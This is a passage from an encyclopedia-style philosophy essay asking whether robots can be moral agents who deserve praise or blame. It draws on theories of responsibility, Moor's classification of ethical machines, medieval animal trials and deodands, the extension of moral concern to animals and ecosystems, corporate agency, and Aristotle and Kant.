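# Whether robots can be moral agents that deserve praise or blame

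## What it means to be a moral agent

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and, on most accounts, can deserve praise or blame for what it does. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moral philosophers and ethicists of technology debate whether a robot could be a moral agent too. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, though philosophers in this debate often also use the word for software with no body.

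When a care robot gives a patient the wrong drug, people blame the manufacturer, the programmer or perhaps the hospital that bought the robot. When a rescue robot finds a survivor, they likewise thank the people behind it. The question is whether the robot itself could ever deserve praise or blame. Most philosophers have assumed that it could not. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, described this as "almost a foregone conclusion" and gave the two usual reasons for it. Robots lack features such as consciousness, empathy and intentionality (the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather), and holding a machine to account seems to make no sense.

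### Agents, patients and causes

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or whose good counts morally for its own sake. An infant is a patient but not an agent, because its parents wrong it if they neglect it, but it does not wrong its father if it tips hot coffee over him. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) says that agents have responsibilities, while patients have rights because harm to them matters. Simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are only patients. Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, uses plainer terms, calling agents moral "producers" and patients moral "consumers".

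It takes more to be a moral agent than to be an agent. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that toddlers act, rather than merely having things happen to them, but are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. A robot that pursues a goal and changes its methods when they fail might likewise be an agent but lack the concepts needed to be a moral agent.

Müller notes that philosophers normally assume every moral agent is also a moral patient. Robots cast some doubt on that assumption, because one can at least imagine a machine that has duties but no welfare that could be harmed. So whether people owe anything to robots is a separate question from whether robots can do wrong.

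Causing a harm is also different from being to blame for it. The baby did cause the burn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. Robots already cause injuries in this sense, as falling beams do. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for an act, not just causing its result. Philosophers have written far more about blame than about praise, partly, the entry suggests, because blame often makes a person liable to sanctions and so seems more pressing.

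### Three senses of responsibility

Even among human adults, responsibility may take more than one form. *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (Levy, 2005) explains two "faces" of responsibility that the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished in 1996. An act is *attributable* to an agent if it expresses who she is and what she values. This requires little control, since she need not have chosen those values. An agent is *accountable* for an act if others could fairly sanction her for it, which requires that she had a reasonable opportunity to meet the standard she broke. A doctor who harms a patient through lack of skill had such an opportunity if she knew what the job demanded and could have declined it.

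David Shoemaker added a third sense in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). A person is *answerable* for an act if others can ask her what reasons she took to justify it and assess her by them. In a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) explains how the three senses fit together. Attributability concerns the quality of a person's character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of her judgment. She must have been able to see the case for acting otherwise, so that it is fair to ask her, "why did you do that instead of not doing it?" Accountability concerns her regard for other people, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger. The philosopher P. F. Strawson counted resentment and gratitude among the reactive attitudes, the responses through which people hold one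 another responsible.

A person can be responsible in some of these three senses but not others. A psychopath's cruelty expresses his character, so other people may fittingly despise him for it. But on Shoemaker's account he is largely unable to see another person's interests as giving him reasons, so there is little point in asking why he did not spare his victim. There is also little point in being angry at him, because to be angry at someone is to demand that he appreciate what he has done. The psychopath's cruelty is therefore attributable to him, but he is neither answerable nor accountable for it. Shoemaker thinks that some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are accountable without being answerable, because their moral judgment may be poor but they can feel what they have done to someone.

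If Shoemaker is right, the question of whether a robot is responsible may have more than one answer. A machine might give a passable explanation of its choice even though being angry at it would be pointless. Tigard (2021) drew on this work in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* to argue that people could hold AI systems responsible in some ways but not in others.

Other philosophers think that Shoemaker distinguishes more kinds of responsibility than necessary. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to his paper, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind. Shoemaker had described a husband, George, who misses every hint and gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers each anniversary, leaving her quietly disappointed. In a companion case, George has been having affairs, and Martha swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker took George to be answerable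 in the first case and accountable in the second. Smith replies that Martha might just as well lose her temper over the flowers, without any change in George or his conduct. In her view, the cases differ only in how serious the failing is, and George is answerable for both in the same way.

Levy objects on different grounds, holding that attributability is not a kind of responsibility, because a person can be bad without being to blame for it. He cites Phineas Gage, a sober and hardworking man who became dissolute after an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull. Levy says that Gage was disagreeable afterwards, but that this did not make him blameworthy. This point applies to machines more easily than most in the literature. A robot with a settled disposition to harm people would be a bad robot, and its owner should switch it off, but it would not necessarily deserve blame. In *Responsibility*,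 a survey of the field, Shoemaker (2020) accepts that theorists do not agree on whether there are one, two or three kinds of responsibility, so a claim about robots that relies on any one count is uncertain too.

### Weaker and stronger senses of "moral agent"

The term "moral agent" is just as unsettled. Semler calls it "a slippery concept" and lists several definitions. Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they are accountable, have duties, and are open to praise and blame. Watson defines them as those who can act competently in moral matters, and adds that they govern themselves and answer to others. Neither makes clear which of the added features a being must have to be a moral agent. Nomy Arpaly, who has an influential theory of when particular acts deserve praise or blame, does not define the term. Semler defines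 a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", roughly, something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler argues that a being could meet this definition without being conscious.

Writers on technology often use "moral agent" in a less demanding sense. Müller observes that some of them borrow the word "agent" from software engineering, where questions of rights and responsibility do not arise. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) uses the term for systems that can identify what matters morally in a situation and take it into account when deciding what to do. Misselhorn's simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner. An ordinary Roomba sucks up any ladybird in its path, but developers have tried to fit a prototype with an ethics module that gives weight to animals' lives. Such a machine would be a moral agent in the weak sense, but hardly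 anyone would think it deserved blame if it killed the ladybird anyway.

Two people can therefore agree about everything the vacuum cleaner does and still disagree about whether to call it a moral agent. Some of the dispute about robots is likewise about the definition. For example, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) defines a moral agent as a being that society should hold to account, assumes that the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve society, and concludes that only humans should count as moral agents. A reader who rejects either the definition or the assumption need not accept the conclusion.

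Judging what a machine produces is also different from judging the machine. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) makes this point about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People can assess a model's output by moral standards, as they might assess an anonymous leaflet, but the paper denies that the model itself can properly be held responsible. People who agree that a "moral agent" is something that can deserve praise or blame can still dispute this claim, because the definition does not settle whether any machine could be one.

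### Moor's four kinds of machine

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, offered a classification that helps to keep the weaker and stronger senses apart.

- *Ethical impact agents* are machines whose operation has good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. Moor's example is the cockpit device that warns pilots when they are too near the ground.
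- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting, belong here.
- *Full ethical agents* make ethical judgments across a wide range of situations and can often justify them, and they also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the example.

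Even simple tools qualify for the two lowest classes on the scale. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), counts a kitchen knife as an ethical impact agent and the blunt plastic knife from an airline meal as an implicit one. Misselhorn doubts that anything in these classes is an agent, because the moral qualities of such devices come entirely from the people who design and use them.

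Moor thought robot ethics should aim at explicit agents, which act *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. Winfield claimed to have built one. His robot simulates the consequences of each possible action, then uses fixed rules for minimising harm to choose among them. He also called it an "ethical zombie", because it cannot choose its rules or justify its decisions afterwards. Winfield's robot seems to fall short of Moor's description, since a robot with one overriding rule has few conflicts of principle to resolve. But in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) had allowed that the line between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be a matter of degree, and Winfield's robot may be close to that line.

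Moor did not think that an explicit agent would deserve blame. If such a robot went wrong, he wrote, people could hold it "causally responsible" and then repair or reprogram it. In his scheme, only full ethical agents might deserve praise or blame, and he left open whether a robot could become one. More recently, Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed the classification's value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

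### Remote control and autonomy

Moor's scale classifies machines by how they handle ethical matters. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, separates two types of robot by who is in control at the time. Telerobots, such as NASA's Mars rovers and the Predator drone, are machines that a person operates from a distance. The operator supplies the intelligence and makes the major decisions, so praise and blame go to the operator, the designers and the programmers, much as they would with any other equipment. The one moral complication Sullins sees is that distance from a battlefield may make it easier for an operator to decide to kill.

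Autonomous robots make at least some of the major decisions about their actions through their own programming. These decisions can be trivial, such as which route a robot vacuum cleaner takes across a floor. "Autonomous" here has its engineering sense, which requires only that no other agent is directly controlling the machine, not that it has free will. While a person temporarily controls an autonomous robot, it counts as a telerobot.

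Misselhorn uses AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best players of the board game Go, to answer the objection that programmers make an autonomous robot's decisions in advance. AlphaGo's designers could not have matched those players themselves and could not anticipate every move it would make. They gave the program procedures for making decisions, but it made the decisions itself. Sullins compares programmers to parents, who influence their children's moral choices without being the only cause of them.

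These replies give some reason to call the machine an agent, but much less reason to blame it. The weather is also unpredictable and beyond anyone's direct control, and it doesn't deserve blame. Sullins agrees that autonomy is not enough to make a robot a moral agent, since bacteria and computer viruses are autonomous in his sense, and he adds two further requirements. Müller says more generally that responsibility implies autonomy, but that a system can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any question of responsibility.

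### Four views

Philosophers who accept all these distinctions still disagree about robots, and they fall broadly into four camps. On the tool view, a robot is an instrument, however sophisticated, and only the people who design, deploy and use it can deserve praise or blame for what it does. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend a "mind-less morality", on which a machine can be a moral agent, with or without a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, adapts to them and operates with some independence. On the capacities view, a machine would become responsible if it gained the right abilities. Daniel Dennett counts having beliefs about its own beliefs among these abilities, and *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) includes both free will and a capacity for moral thought. On the relational view, moral agency depends on how people treat a machine and the place they give it among themselves,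 so examining the machine alone could not establish whether it is a moral agent.

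## How moral concern spread from humans to animals and environments

Of these four views, the tool view is the closest to what most Western philosophers have traditionally held, that human beings are the only creatures on earth responsible for what they do. Christian theologians also blamed the fallen angels, whom they credited with reason and a will, for rebelling against God. Kantians similarly hold that only persons are moral agents, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998). Neither test, having reason and a will or being a person, excludes robots by definition, although hardly anyone who applied them had machines in mind.

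Some European legal practices fit the traditional view less well. For several centuries, some courts put animals on trial for murder, and in England the Crown could confiscate a cart that had run someone over.

### Pigs on trial

In *Casting Justice Before Swine*, Gins (2023) reports that historians have documented over 200 legal actions against animals in premodern Europe, more than a quarter of them against pigs. Secular courts tried individual domestic animals that had killed or injured someone, and usually sentenced them to death. Church courts dealt with swarms of pests that were ruining crops. According to *Animal Trials* (Dinzelbacher, 2002), a messenger ordered the vermin to appear on a set date, and the judge took one in his hand and commanded it to leave the area. If the vermin stayed, he cursed and excommunicated them. In 1520 a judge at Glurns in Tyrol banished the local field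 mice but gave the youngest and the pregnant ones a temporary reprieve.

An unusually full record survives of the 1457 trial of a sow and her six piglets at Savigny in Burgundy. They had been caught eating a five-year-old boy named Jehan Martin. Nine named witnesses attended, along with a lawyer who served the Duke of Burgundy. The court found that the sow had "committed and perpetrated" murder, and it brought in an executioner from about 60 kilometres away to hang her by her hind feet from a tree. Nobody could prove that the piglets had eaten any of the boy, so the court offered to return them to their owner, Jehan Bailly, if he would vouch for their future conduct, but he refused.

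Historians disagree about what the people at such trials believed. Dinzelbacher takes the documents fairly literally, since a summons makes sense only if the insects could understand it and choose whether to obey. In 1595 the authorities in Leiden recorded that a dog had confessed, without torture, to biting a child, and they ordered its public execution to deter other dogs. He concludes that people of the time thought animals could be like humans in moments of exceptional danger. He doesn't think this belief explains the trials by itself, and also points to causes such as economic insecurity, the spread of Roman legal procedure and the comfort of ritual.

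Gins thinks this reading relies on the modern assumption that only a person can be a criminal. At Savigny the court named Bailly, not the sow, as the defendant and treated him as negligent. The clerk used the language of deliberate murder, but he also described the pigs as Bailly's property and never gave them names. In Gins's account, the trial reaffirmed that humans stood above animals. He told the University of Groningen (2022) that medieval people clearly knew animals could not follow the proceedings and had no sense of guilt.

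Some of the cases may not have been trials. The historian Joyce Salisbury wrote that a court at Fontenay, near Paris, convicted a pig in 1266 on the assumption that it had freely chosen to kill. Frank, in *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, went back to the sources and found only that a steward had burned a pig *en la cour*, which he takes to mean "in the courtyard". He suspects the steward wanted to destroy meat that people considered impure. Phillips, in *Animals were imprisoned in jails where humans were incarcerated*, an excerpt from a recent history of cats, says there is no explicit evidence that anyone involved thought animals were rational in the way humans are. But he thinks the proceedings strongly implied that the animals were culpable, and he treats the question as unresolved.

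Learned critics had rejected the idea of a guilty animal early on. In 1283 the French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir argued that crime requires intent, and that animals cannot form criminal intent because they do not know good from bad. He added that punishing them was pointless, since a culprit has to understand what the punishment is for. Thomas Aquinas agreed that animals could not be guilty. In 1666 a member of a Protestant church council in Bern said that an ox had never received any law and so could not sin by breaking one. Dinzelbacher found almost no written law that provided for animal trials. The traditional view is therefore a good account of what philosophers and jurists thought, but a weaker one of what courts did.

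### Things given to God

England had hardly any animal trials, but it had the deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". If an animal or object caused a person's death, its owner forfeited it, and the king's almoner was supposed to sell it and spend the money on pious causes. The examples in *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (Butler, 2020) include horses, a pot of scalding water and a hen that started a house fire.

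A deodand was an object forfeited because it had killed someone, and the main rule was that it had to be moving at the time. After a man died in a mill in 1377, jurors declared only the moving part a deodand, so the miller lost three shillings instead of his livelihood. In 1386 an epileptic boy fell from a ship in Boston, Lincolnshire, and hit his head on some rocks. The jurors could have taken the ship, but they blamed the rocks, which they valued at fourpence. Other officials used the rule to make money, and seized a cart's cargo of wool and cheese along with the cart. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, largely because railway companies objected to losing trains.

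The Boston jurors probably did not think the rocks were guilty. Hockstad (2023), in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*, cites historians who saw the deodand as a form of atonement. In Jacob Finkelstein's account, an unnatural death was at least a "quasi-crime" for which the community had to make amends to God. Some earlier practices look more like blame. The ancient Athenians, for example, put stones, beams and pieces of iron on trial when they had killed someone. But a community can take a thing away because of what it caused without deciding that the thing deserved it. Modern courts do this when they order a dangerous dog killed. Phillips notes that such orders are usually meant to prevent another attack and involve no formal finding of guilt.

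### From suffering to ecosystems

By the end of the eighteenth century, animal trials had become rare, and philosophers were beginning to argue that people could wrong animals. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued this in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). His test was whether a being can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. He pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby, so anyone who made reason the test would have to exclude the baby too.

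Peter Singer revived this argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975). A being that can suffer or enjoy itself has interests, and Singer argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. He called discounting an animal's pain because of its species "speciesism" and compared it to racism. Many philosophers still base moral status on sentience, as Bentham and Singer did. *Moral Status*, a chapter in a more recent book, argues that all sentient beings have moral status and that nothing else does, because only sentient beings have interests.

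Tom Regan objected that a utilitarian could still sacrifice one animal for the benefit of others. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that any "subject-of-a-life" has a right to respectful treatment. He used the term for beings with beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of their own future and a life that can go better or worse for them. People already grant this right to young children who cannot reason about morality, and Regan saw no good reason to deny it to mammals with similar minds.

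Kenneth Goodpaster thought that even Bentham's test left out too much. In "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978), he proposed that being alive is enough to merit moral consideration. He argued that sentience evolved because it helps organisms stay alive, so it would be strange to value sentience but not the life it serves. Trees feel nothing, but they need sun and water, and someone who wants to pave over their roots can take those needs into account.

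Other writers extended moral concern beyond individual organisms. Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, held in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community, which includes soils and waters as well as plants and animals. He recalled that Odysseus hanged a dozen slave girls, and that the Greeks saw nothing wrong in it because the girls were his property. Leopold argued that people still regarded land as property, although they belonged to the same community as the land and depended on it.

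In 1973 Richard Routley supported a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. The last man on earth destroys every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if need be. No other people are left for him to harm, so his actions would not be wrong if only human interests mattered. Routley thought the man plainly does wrong, and concluded that nature has value apart from its use to people. Someone who does not share his reaction has little reason to accept the conclusion.

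In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that guardians should be able to sue on behalf of forests and rivers. Courts would count the injury to the river itself and spend any damages on restoring it. He pointed out that the law had once refused rights to women and children, and that each extension of rights had seemed unthinkable beforehand. Companies also had rights, although they could speak only through their lawyers. Stone suggested that a river's trust fund could pay for the damage done by its floods. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament went some way towards his proposal by giving the Whanganui River the rights, duties and liabilities of a legal person. A river with liabilities might have to pay compensation for a flood, but it would not deserve blame, just as the mill did not deserve blame for the death in 1377.

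### Whether the circle should take in robots

In 1869 the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky described a circle of benevolence that expands from the family to the nation, then to all humanity, and finally to animals. Singer later called a book *The Expanding Circle*. Robots might seem to come next, and one could put the argument for treating them as responsible like this:

1. People once gave full moral standing to only some human beings, and have since extended moral standing to all humans, to animals and to ecosystems.
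2. Each time, opponents of the change relied on a difference that does not matter morally, such as skin colour or species.
3. Those who deny that robots could be moral agents rely on a difference of the same kind, such as being made of metal instead of flesh.
4. So people should accept sufficiently sophisticated robots as moral agents.

The first premise is about moral patients, but the conclusion is about moral agents. The thinkers who extended moral concern beyond humans distinguished the two. Goodpaster defined a morally considerable being as one that deserves consideration *from* rational moral agents, and he didn't suggest that trees might be among those agents. Regan said that animals can do neither right nor wrong, so a wolf that kills a sheep does not violate the sheep's rights. Singer likewise thought it made no sense to hold animals responsible for eating one another. In Routley's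 story, the man is the only agent, and his victims are all other living things.

Environmental ethics as a whole also adds to the duties of existing moral agents without adding new agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, moral agents have a direct duty to protect anything that has value in itself, or at least not to damage it. Light (2012), in *Finding a Future for Environmental Ethics*, credits the field with expanding our understanding of the responsibilities that humans may have to natural entities. The philosopher Robin Attfield says in 3:16's *Environmental and Global Ethics* that the ethic of stewardship he defends makes human agents and collectives responsible for how they treat the natural world.

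The third premise is doubtful as well. Bentham made it easier to qualify for moral concern when he replaced reason with suffering as the test, because a being can suffer without understanding anything. But whether a being deserves blame does seem to depend on what it understands, which was Beaumanoir's objection to trying pigs. Someone who denies that robots are responsible because robots don't understand what they are doing may be wrong about robots, but is not making the same mistake as someone who judges people by skin colour.

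Earlier extensions of moral standing to more human beings did not usually create new agents either. Slave-owning societies punished enslaved people for their crimes. In *Federalist* No. 54 (1788), James Madison set out the argument that American law, by making a slave punishable for violence against others, regarded him "as a moral person, not as a mere article of property". The law held enslaved people to blame for their crimes long before it gave them the protection that other people had.

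The history does support the weaker conclusion that it would be unwise to dismiss robots without examining what they can do, because people have often wrongly been sure that beings unlike themselves lacked some important capacity. But people have also made the opposite mistake. If Dinzelbacher is right, some courts credited pigs and beetles with far more understanding than they had, and in that case progress meant no longer treating them as agents.

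The argument would be stronger if it concluded that robots are moral patients, but it would still need evidence that robots meet one of the criteria. Nye and Yoldas, in *Artificial Moral Patients*, argue that people could owe an AI system duties not to harm it only if it had a mind. A machine that cannot suffer, is not alive and has no welfare of its own fails the tests of Bentham, Goodpaster and Regan.

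### Companies as moral agents

Companies are a closer precedent for robots, because philosophers who argue for including companies usually want to include them as agents. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), Peter French argued that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for which decisions count as the company's own. When managers follow these procedures, their separate acts and intentions combine into a corporate decision. The company's reason for the decision, such as an established policy, can then differ from the personal reasons of the managers who voted for it. French concluded that companies act intentionally and can be morally responsible.

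Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more formal argument in *Group Agency* (2011), which starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three judges must decide whether a man broke a contract. The first believes the contract forbade a certain action and the man took it. The second believes the contract forbade the action but the man did not take it. The third believes he took it but the contract did not forbid it. Two of the three judges accept each point, but only one thinks the man broke the contract. If the court votes on the two points separately and combines the results, it will find that he broke the contract, even though most of its members think he did not.

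A group that wants to be consistent over time must sometimes make judgments that are not simply those of its members added together. List and Pettit argue that people can properly hold an agent responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can make a moral judgment about the options, and has enough control to choose between them. They think well-organised groups can meet all three conditions.

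Pettit had earlier explained why this matters in practice. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the courts convicted nobody. If only individuals can be responsible, Pettit argued, there may be too little blame to account for the disaster, because each person may have a reasonable excuse.

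Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983, against views like French's, that companies are not responsible for anything, because every corporate act is something that a human being does with his or her own body. Even those who side with French or with List and Pettit may doubt that the precedent covers robots. A company can make moral judgments because it has members who understand morality and can object at meetings. If they feel the force of public blame, they can also reform the company. A robot has no such members, so it would have to understand morality itself. Corporate agency, if it is genuine, does show that an agent can be responsible without having a single body or feelings of its own.

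### Animals that act for moral reasons

Some philosophers have also reconsidered whether animals are only moral patients. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands argues that some animals act for moral reasons. An elephant that tries to lift a dying companion to her feet may be acting from concern, and her companion's distress is a good moral reason to help. The usual objection is that an elephant cannot examine her motives and therefore has no control over them. Rowlands replies that examining their motives does not automatically give people control over them, because people may have no more control over what they think during that examination than over the motives themselves. He calls such animals moral *subjects* rather than moral agents, a term he reserves for beings that deserve praise or blame.

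In experiments that Jules Masserman and his colleagues published in 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most of them came to prefer a different chain, which brought less food but no shock, and one stopped pulling either chain for 12 days. They may have cared about the other monkey, or they may just have found its distress unpleasant to watch.

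Sullins goes a little further than Rowlands. He thinks a good guide dog deserves praise along with its trainer, and that dogs may even have "some meagre moral responsibilities". He also says that some robots already have more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer. But he gives two reasons for praising the dog, and the first is that anything that performs its function well shares in the value of the actions it makes possible, which is also true of a good hammer. The second is that dogs have wants and a well-being of their own, and here the comparison with present robots is weakest. Rowlands counts some animals as moral subjects because of emotions such as concern, so his precedent would similarly support only the case for a robot that had emotions or something else that could play the same part.

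*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) includes animals and organisations among moral agents by a much less demanding standard. The standard does not require a mind, so an animal or a company can qualify without anything like the elephant's concern.

### How agents and patients could be related

The 2011 version of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* describes five possible relations between the class of moral agents and the class of moral patients:

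- The two classes are identical, as Kantians hold.
- All agents are patients, but some patients are not agents. Singer and Regan take this view, with animals as the extra patients.
- All patients are agents, but some agents are not patients.
- The classes overlap, and each has some members that the other lacks.
- The classes have no members in common.

The last possibility can be ruled out because adult humans belong to both. The table shows where the writers discussed so far would place five kinds of thing.

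| | Moral patient? | Moral agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | Normal adults are; infants are not |
| Dogs | Yes, for Bentham, Singer and Regan | Not on most accounts, though Rowlands thinks that some animals act for moral reasons |
| Rivers | Yes, for Leopold; no, according to *Moral Status* | No |
| Companies | Not in their own right, for List and Pettit | Yes, for French and for List and Pettit |
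| Robots | Only if they have minds, for Nye and Yoldas | Disputed |

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* gives little credit to the third and fourth relations, because both require an agent that could not be a patient. Its example is a supernatural being like Aristotle's God, who affects the world but is never affected by it. Companies are a more ordinary example. List and Pettit think a company can be responsible for what it does, but that its interests matter only so far as they serve people's interests. A robot that had duties but no welfare would be in the same position. If such agents exist, and animals are patients but not agents, the fourth relation is correct.

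Floridi and Sanders can avoid this result because they also widen the class of patients. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, they define an evil action as one that damages a patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily. They choose "damage" over "harm" because "harm" suggests a creature with a nervous system, and their theory is meant to cover data as well as living things. On this account, computing adds both agents and patients, and a robot can be both without feeling anything. Anyone who doubts that deleting a file could wrong the file will find it easier to accept that some agents are not patients.

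## What the main ethical theories require of a responsible agent

Philosophers who extended moral concern to animals and ecosystems had little need to examine what makes an agent responsible, because they assumed that responsible agents were human. The main ethical theories do define responsible agents, mostly without mentioning species. Their common idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a responsible agent must have certain powers and capacities. The theories disagree about which capacities matter, so a robot might qualify under one but not another.

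Suppose a delivery robot comes across a pedestrian who has fallen on an icy pavement. It calls an ambulance and waits beside her until help arrives, so it misses its delivery. Does the robot deserve praise, or has it only worked well?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* points out that people often praise buildings, works of art and loyal pets, although they could not blame them. Anyone can praise the robot in the same way. It is harder to say whether the robot deserves the kind of praise that has blame as its opposite. One test is whether it would have deserved blame if it had driven round her.

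### Aristotle on voluntary action and character

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people praise and blame voluntary acts, but pardon or pity involuntary ones. An act is involuntary if it results from compulsion or ignorance. A man acts under compulsion when the cause lies outside him and he contributes nothing, as when the wind carries him off. He acts from ignorance when, for example, he mistakes his son for an enemy, or sets off a catapult while trying to show someone how it works. An act is voluntary when it begins in an agent who knows the particular circumstances.

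The robot's act begins in the robot, at least if no remote operator made it stop. Whether it knew the circumstances depends on what its sensors and software picked up. If they registered only an obstacle of a certain size, the robot did not know a person was in front of it and helped her by accident. If it had driven past because of dirt on its camera, it would have acted from ignorance. Aristotle calls such an act involuntary only if the agent later regrets it, so it would also matter whether the robot did.

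Children and animals also act voluntarily, in Aristotle's view, but they do not *choose*. He defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". The agent wants some end, works backwards from it to a means it can act on now, and then wants to do that. He says people do not deliberate about their ends, just as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. So even if engineers gave a delivery robot its ends, that does not show that it cannot choose. But choice is a kind of desire, and it is far from obvious that the robot wants anything.

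To act virtuously, according to the second book of Aristotle's *The Nicomachean Ethics*, an agent must also know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character. Aristotle compares the virtuous person to a grammarian, who writes a grammatical sentence from his own knowledge rather than by luck or because another person told him what to write. People acquire a firm character through practice, becoming just by doing just acts as builders learn by building. A stone will never learn to move upwards, even if someone throws it up ten thousand times. A robot that engineers train on thousands of examples is more like the apprentice builder than the stone.

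Much of the training that Aristotle thinks virtue requires is training of the feelings. A man who gladly gives up bodily pleasures is temperate, but one who resents giving them up is self-indulgent. But feelings are not enough by themselves. A wounded animal that charges at a hunter is not brave, because it acts from pain and not for the sake of something noble. A robot that felt nothing would have no fears or pleasures to train, so it could not be brave or temperate in Aristotle's sense, however reliably it behaved.

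One might deny the robot credit for its character because its engineers formed it. Aristotle considers a similar objection about people and replies that they are partly responsible for their own characters. An unjust man became unjust by cheating when he could have refrained. He may be unable to change now, just as someone who has thrown a stone cannot get it back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply "neat but rather unconvincing", because many vices form in childhood, before a person can deliberate well. If that is right, many people are no more responsible for their characters than the robot is for its own, and anyone who denies the robot credit because of its training must also explain why a well brought-up person deserves any.

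On Aristotle's account, a robot that recognised a person in trouble might have acted voluntarily, as a dog can. It would deserve praise for its virtue only if it also had desires and feelings that practice had shaped.

### Kant on rational beings and freedom

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), says that the command not to lie holds "not merely for human beings" but for every rational being. He derives morality from reason rather than human nature, so rational beings on another planet would have the same basic duties as people, as would a rational robot, if there could be one.

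Rationality in this sense takes more than calculation. Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their *conception* of laws, a capacity he calls the will. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. A robot that stops because its code contains a rule about fallen pedestrians may likewise have no idea of the rule. To have a will, it would have to grasp the rule as a principle and stop because the principle required it.

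A robot would also have to be able to test its principles. Kant's test is whether the agent could will that everyone acted on the same principle. Someone who makes a promise he does not mean to keep fails the test, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe promises and his own would be useless. A man who prefers not to help others also fails, because he will sometimes need help himself and so cannot will that everyone do the same. Although this second argument seems to assume an agent with needs, it may require only an agent with goals that it cannot always reach alone, such as a delivery robot stuck in the snow.

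The more difficult requirement is freedom. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argues that nobody can be morally responsible without "transcendental" freedom, which means independence from all prior causes in nature. Other philosophers had said that an act is free if its causes lie inside the agent, which Kant calls a "wretched subterfuge". A clock moves its own hands and a wound-up roasting spit turns by itself, but neither is free, and Kant thinks it makes no difference if the causes are ideas instead of springs. A person with only this sort of freedom would be like the mechanical flute player and duck that Jacques de Vaucanson built in the 1730s, and self-consciousness would only make that person "a thinking automaton".

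A robot that is autonomous in the engineering sense sounds much like Kant's turnspit, but Kant's argument is about human beings, and he thinks their actions are caused too. If we knew all of a man's motives and circumstances, he says, we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse. He holds that the man is still free, because the chain of causes belongs to the world as it appears to us and not to the man as he is in himself. So being able to predict everything a robot does would not show that it is unfree. Kant also thinks that people can be free even though God created them, although an engineer, unlike God, is a cause within the world of appearances.

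Nobody can observe the freedom that Kant requires for responsibility in another person or in a robot. Kant thinks people know they are free because they are aware that the moral law binds them. The *Groundwork* argues that any being that cannot act except "under the idea of freedom" counts as free for moral purposes, and that we must attribute that idea to every rational being with a will. Whether a robot counts as free then depends on whether it has a will. Kant defines the will as belonging to "living beings, insofar as they are rational", which would exclude robots by definition. But his argument relies on their being rational, not on their being alive, so a follower of Kant could probably drop the word "living" without weakening the argument much.

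### Moral worth and the right reasons

Even a being with a will can do the right thing without earning moral credit. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers, even children, the same price as everyone else because it is good for business. His conduct conforms to duty, but it has no moral worth because he does not act *from* duty.

The robot's owners might have had a similar reason for programming it to stop, since a video of their robot driving past an injured woman would be bad for sales. In that case the company would be acting out of self-interest, and the robot might have no motive, good or bad.

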